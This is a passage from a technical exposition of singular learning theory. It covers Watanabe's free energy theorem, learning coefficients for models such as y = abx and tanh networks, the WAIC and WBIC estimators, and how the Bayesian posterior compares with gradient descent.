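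### Quantities on which equivalent parameters agree

In the one-state system, reversing the signs of both b and c doesn't change the model's predictions. If the prior has the same symmetry, the posterior means of b and c are both zero, and a model with those values predicts no delayed response. The posterior mean of the product bc doesn't have this problem, because reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged. Bryutkin and colleagues observed a similar failure at 50 time steps, where the posterior mean of the standard parameters gave a nearly constant output but the posterior mode gave reasonable predictions.

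In *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, Plummer (2026) calls a quantity distribution-invariant if it takes the same value at any two parameters that give the same distribution. Examples are the output of a neural network (but not its individual weights), the product AB in a matrix factorisation, and |μ| in an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(−μ, 1).

Working with invariant quantities requires no canonical form. For linear systems, Bryutkin and colleagues prove that an invariant quantity has the same posterior in the standard and canonical forms if the standard prior induces the canonical prior. Working with these quantities also makes sampling easier when the optima are symmetric copies. A sampler that stays near one copy still gives the right averages for invariant quantities, so convergence checks should use them instead of the raw parameters. A continuous family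 of equivalent parameters can still slow the sampler down.

Invariance does not restore the Gaussian limit, however. If the data come from N(0, 1), the excess loss of the mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(−μ, 1) is about μ⁴/4, so a Gaussian interval for |μ| would be wrong even though |μ| is invariant.

### Watanabe's free energy theorem

The third option is an expansion that covers regular and singular cases together. Let K(w) = L(w) − L(w0) be the excess loss, and let V(ε) be the prior probability that K(w) is below ε. As ε tends to zero,

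V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1),

where λ is the learning coefficient and m the multiplicity. In the regular case, the region is an ellipsoid with a radius of order √ε, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. If the prior is positive on W0, then λ is never more than d/2. Watanabe's theorem is

F_n = n L_n(w0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1),

where O_p(1) is a random term that stays bounded in probability. The expected loss on new data is L(w0) + λ/n + o(1/n).

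The theorem has hypotheses of its own, which Watanabe states in his review and, in more detail for realisable q, in Watanabe (2018), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*:

1. **Compactness.** W is closed and bounded, and inequalities between analytic functions define its boundary.
2. **Analyticity.** The extra loss f(x, w) from using w in place of w0 is analytic in w, with enough finite moments (six in the 2018 paper).
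3. **Prior.** The prior density is a smooth positive function times a nonnegative analytic one.
4. **Relatively finite variance.** All optimal parameters give the same distribution, and the mean of f² is at most a constant times K(w).

These hypotheses exclude some simple models. If the mean of a regression is a sin(bx) and b has no upper limit, the curve can oscillate fast enough to pass as close as we like to every observation, so L_n has no minimiser. Watanabe's counterexample for the prior is a density proportional to exp(−1/w²) near the optimum w = 0, where it is smooth but not analytic. With this prior and the model N(w, 1), the free energy minus n L_n(w0) grows like √(2n) instead of log n.

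The variance condition is the noise bound from the first section. It can fail when there are several optimal distributions, as we have seen, but also when the optimum is unique. In the Cauchy example with half of q at −1 and half at 1, K(w) is about w⁴/8 near zero, while the mean of f² is about w². The volume formula gives λ = ¼, so we would expect a penalty of 1.7 at n = 1,000. Instead, the leading effect is an average decrease of about 0.79n^(1/3), or 7.9, because ŵ fits the noise so well.

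### From quadratic expansions to products of powers

The regular derivation replaced the loss by a quadratic. Near a singular optimum no quadratic works, but a theorem that Hironaka proved in 1964, known as resolution of singularities, provides a substitute. It says that we can cover the neighbourhood of W0 with finitely many coordinate patches w = g(u), in each of which

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

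and the prior density times the volume factor of g is |u₁|^(h₁) ⋯ |u_d|^(h_d) times a positive function. The exponents are nonnegative integers.

Write u^k for u₁^(k₁) ⋯ u_d^(k_d). By the variance condition, f is divisible by u^k, which gives

n(L_n(g(u)) − L_n(w0)) = n(u^k)² − √n u^k ξ_n(u),

where ξ_n converges to a Gaussian process. In the region that dominates the integral, √n u^k is of order one, so both terms on the right are too. The noise therefore affects only the bounded term of the free energy.

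A coordinate u_j by itself contributes a factor of order n^(−(h_j+1)/(2k_j)) to the integral. The smallest value of (h_j+1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches is λ. If several coordinates in a patch attain λ, each one after the first adds a factor of log n, and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain λ in any one patch.

The regular loss a² + b² shows that the method recovers the usual answer. Substituting b = av gives a²(1 + v²), and the volume factor is |a|. The exponent for a is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which is d/2. (A second patch, with the roles of a and b exchanged, gives the same value.)

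### The model y = abx + noise

Let x have mean square 1, let the noise be standard Gaussian, and suppose that the true slope ab is zero. The excess loss is a²b²/2, which is already a product of powers. Both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, so they tie at ½, and therefore λ = ½ and m = 2. At n = 1,000, the leading penalty is

½ log 1,000 − log log 1,000 = 3.45 − 1.93 = 1.52.

BIC counts two parameters and gives 6.91.

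We can check these values for a and b uniform on [−1, 1]. The slope g = ab has prior density ½ log(1/|g|), which is infinite at zero. In a sample where the x values have mean square 1 and are uncorrelated with the noise, the marginal likelihood reduces to a one-dimensional integral over g. The table gives the free energy minus n L_n(w0). The WBIC row uses an estimator described below.

| | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
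|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.82 | 4.66 |
| λ log n − (m − 1) log log n | 1.52 | 4.28 |
| WBIC | 2.35 | 5.80 |
| BIC | 6.91 | 13.82 |

BIC underestimates the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 160 at n = 1,000 and about 9,500 at n = 1,000,000. The singular formula is much closer, but it omits bounded terms, which can matter in a close comparison between models. The omitted terms also converge slowly here. The formula's gap from the exact value is 0.30 in the first column and 0.38 in the second, and its limit is 0.47.

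As in the N(w³, 1) example, reparametrising by the slope g gives a penalty of ½ log n only if we also change the prior, for instance to a flat one. The original prior, written as a density in g, is infinite at g = 0, which produces the log log n term.

The coefficients also depend on the unknown truth. If the true slope is 0.3, the optimal set is a smooth curve and λ is still ½, but m is 1.

With more units, finding the right coordinates takes more work. Watanabe, in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines*, treats the regression function a tanh(bx) + c tanh(dx) when the true function is zero. Near the origin, the excess loss is comparable to

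(ab + cd)² + (ab³ + cd³)².

He substitutes a = s, b = t³v − tzv, c = zvs and d = t. The first bracket becomes s t³ v, and the second becomes a multiple of it, so the loss is s²t⁶v² times a positive function. The volume factor is |s t³ v|. The exponents are 1 for s, (3 + 1)/6 = 2/3 for t and 1 for v, so λ = 2/3 and m = 1. At n = 1,000, the leading penalty is 4.6, compared with 13.8 from BIC. A single tanh unit has the same coefficients as y = abx, so the second unit adds about 3.1 to the penalty, compared with 6.9 under BIC.

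Watanabe's review lists models with known coefficients λ, including normal mixtures, matrix factorisations and Boltzmann machines. Each model required its own calculation. The singular BIC (sBIC) replaces d/2 with an estimate of λ, which avoids sampling from the posterior but depends on calculations like these.

### Estimating prediction error with WAIC

WAIC and WBIC can be computed without knowing λ or testing for regularity. WAIC, which adds the functional variance to the training loss, matches the average loss on new data to order 1/n even in singular models, if the data are independent and the hypotheses above hold.

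The reason is a relation that Watanabe calls an equation of state. On the sample, the averaged predictive distribution has a smaller loss than a single posterior draw has on average. Twice this difference equals, on average and to order 1/n, the increase in the predictive distribution's loss from the sample to new data. Both sample losses can be computed without knowing q or λ. Plummer points out that the variance term in WAIC is also invariant, so movement among equivalent parameters adds nothing to it.

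Watanabe tests WAIC in 200 trials on the earlier matrix factorisation, with H = 6, true rank 2 and n = 200. The theory predicts an excess loss of λ/n = 0.12 on new data. The table shows each estimate minus the sample entropy.

| | Average | Root mean square difference from the actual excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Actual excess loss on new data | 0.117 | |
| WAIC | 0.118 | 0.049 |
| Adjusted cross-validation | 0.117 | 0.039 |
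| AIC | 0.150 | 0.062 |
| DIC | −1.262 | 1.469 |

AIC is close to 30/200, the value for a regular model with 60 parameters. The deviance information criterion (DIC) evaluates the loss at the posterior mean of the parameters, so it probably fails for the same reason as the plug-in predictions for linear systems.

WAIC is right on average, but its errors have an unfortunate direction. Watanabe proves that

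(G_n − L(w0)) + (WAIC per observation − L_n(w0)) = 2λ/n + o_p(1/n).

When the first bracket is unusually large, the second is unusually small. In the model N(w, 1) with truth 0, for example, a sample mean of x̄ raises the loss on new data by x̄²/2 and lowers WAIC, relative to L_n(w0), by the same amount. WAIC is therefore lowest, relative to L_n(w0), when the sample is most misleading. Leave-one-out cross-validation has the same weakness.

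Adjusted cross-validation reduces it by computing the leave-one-out loss on one half of the sample and testing predictions from that half on the other half. It had the smallest error in the table, but it estimates the loss of a model trained on only half the data, so Watanabe has to rescale the excess loss. Comparing the variances for singular models is still an open problem.

### Estimating the free energy with WBIC

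WBIC is the average of n L_n(w) over a posterior in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n. To see why this helps, let F(β) be the free energy when the likelihood is raised to the power β. Its derivative is the average of n L_n(w) over the corresponding posterior. Since F(0) = 0 and F(1) = F_n, this average equals F_n exactly at some β between 0 and 1. When β is small, the average is roughly n L_n(w0) + λ/β, and setting β = 1/log n turns the second term into λ log n.

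In the matrix factorisation with H = 6, WBIC per observation minus the sample entropy averaged 0.49, compared with 0.48 for the leading formula with the true λ and 0.64 for BIC. The BIC value already excludes the 36 parameters made redundant by symmetries, so removing the symmetries did not correct it.

However, WBIC matches the free energy only in its log n term. In the y = abx example, its error grows from 0.53 at n = 1,000 to 1.14 at n = 1,000,000 because it misses the log log n term. It also misses most of the effect of the prior, and it needs a separate sampling run at the lower power. If two models' WBIC values differ by only one or two, that is too small a difference to choose between them, and computing the marginal likelihoods directly is worth the extra effort.

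### The exact posterior and gradient descent

All of these results describe the exact Bayesian posterior and may not hold for approximations to it. Watanabe notes that in singular models the variational free energy, which comes from approximating the posterior by independent blocks of parameters, has a different coefficient of log n from the exact free energy. Networks trained by gradient descent are even further from the exact posterior, and researchers disagree about how much singular theory applies to them.

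Levine explains that, among parameters that fit equally well, the posterior increasingly concentrates near those with the smallest learning coefficient as n grows. When the coefficients tie, it favours the largest multiplicity. In the y = abx example, every point on the two optimal lines fits equally well, but the posterior concentrates where the lines cross, at a = b = 0. The prior probability that |a| and |b| are both below 0.1 is 1 percent. The posterior probability is 6 percent at n = 1,000 and 39 percent at n = 1,000,000, and it tends to one.

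Gradient descent with very small steps on the same loss has no such tendency. It keeps a² − b² constant, so a path from (0.8, 0.5) ends on the line b = 0 at a = √0.39 ≈ 0.62. A path from a random starting point in the square has a 3.5 percent probability of ending within 0.1 of the crossing, however large n is.

Stochastic gradient descent updates the parameters using one observation at a time. With step size η, an observation with residual r = y − abx changes a to a + ηrxb and b to b + ηrxa. Each step therefore multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r²x². With η = 0.01, the difference shrinks by a factor of e about every 10,000 steps, and the parameters drift along the line towards the crossing. The posterior also favours this point, but how strongly stochastic gradient descent favours it depends on the step size and the training time, not on n or the prior.

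It is unknown whether this agreement extends to real networks. Levine supports a connection between training and Bayesian inference by citing work by Khan and Rue that derives stochastic gradient descent and other optimisers as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. The learning coefficients measured during training, described earlier, fit some of the theory's predictions, but they do not show that training selects solutions as the posterior would.

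Even for linear networks with several layers, where the training equations have exact solutions, one obstacle is that the definition of the local learning coefficient fails at saddle points. When training starts from small weights, the network passes close to a series of these points as it learns one component of the target at a time. At a saddle point, some nearby parameters have lower loss, so the volume that defines the coefficient does not shrink to zero with the tolerance. Levine's list of open problems includes finding a suitable replacement for the coefficient and comparing it with the path of gradient descent.

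For a trained network, the loss on held-out data measures prediction error without assuming any connection between training and the posterior. WAIC and WBIC need draws from the posterior, and their guarantees do not apply to the single parameter that training reached.
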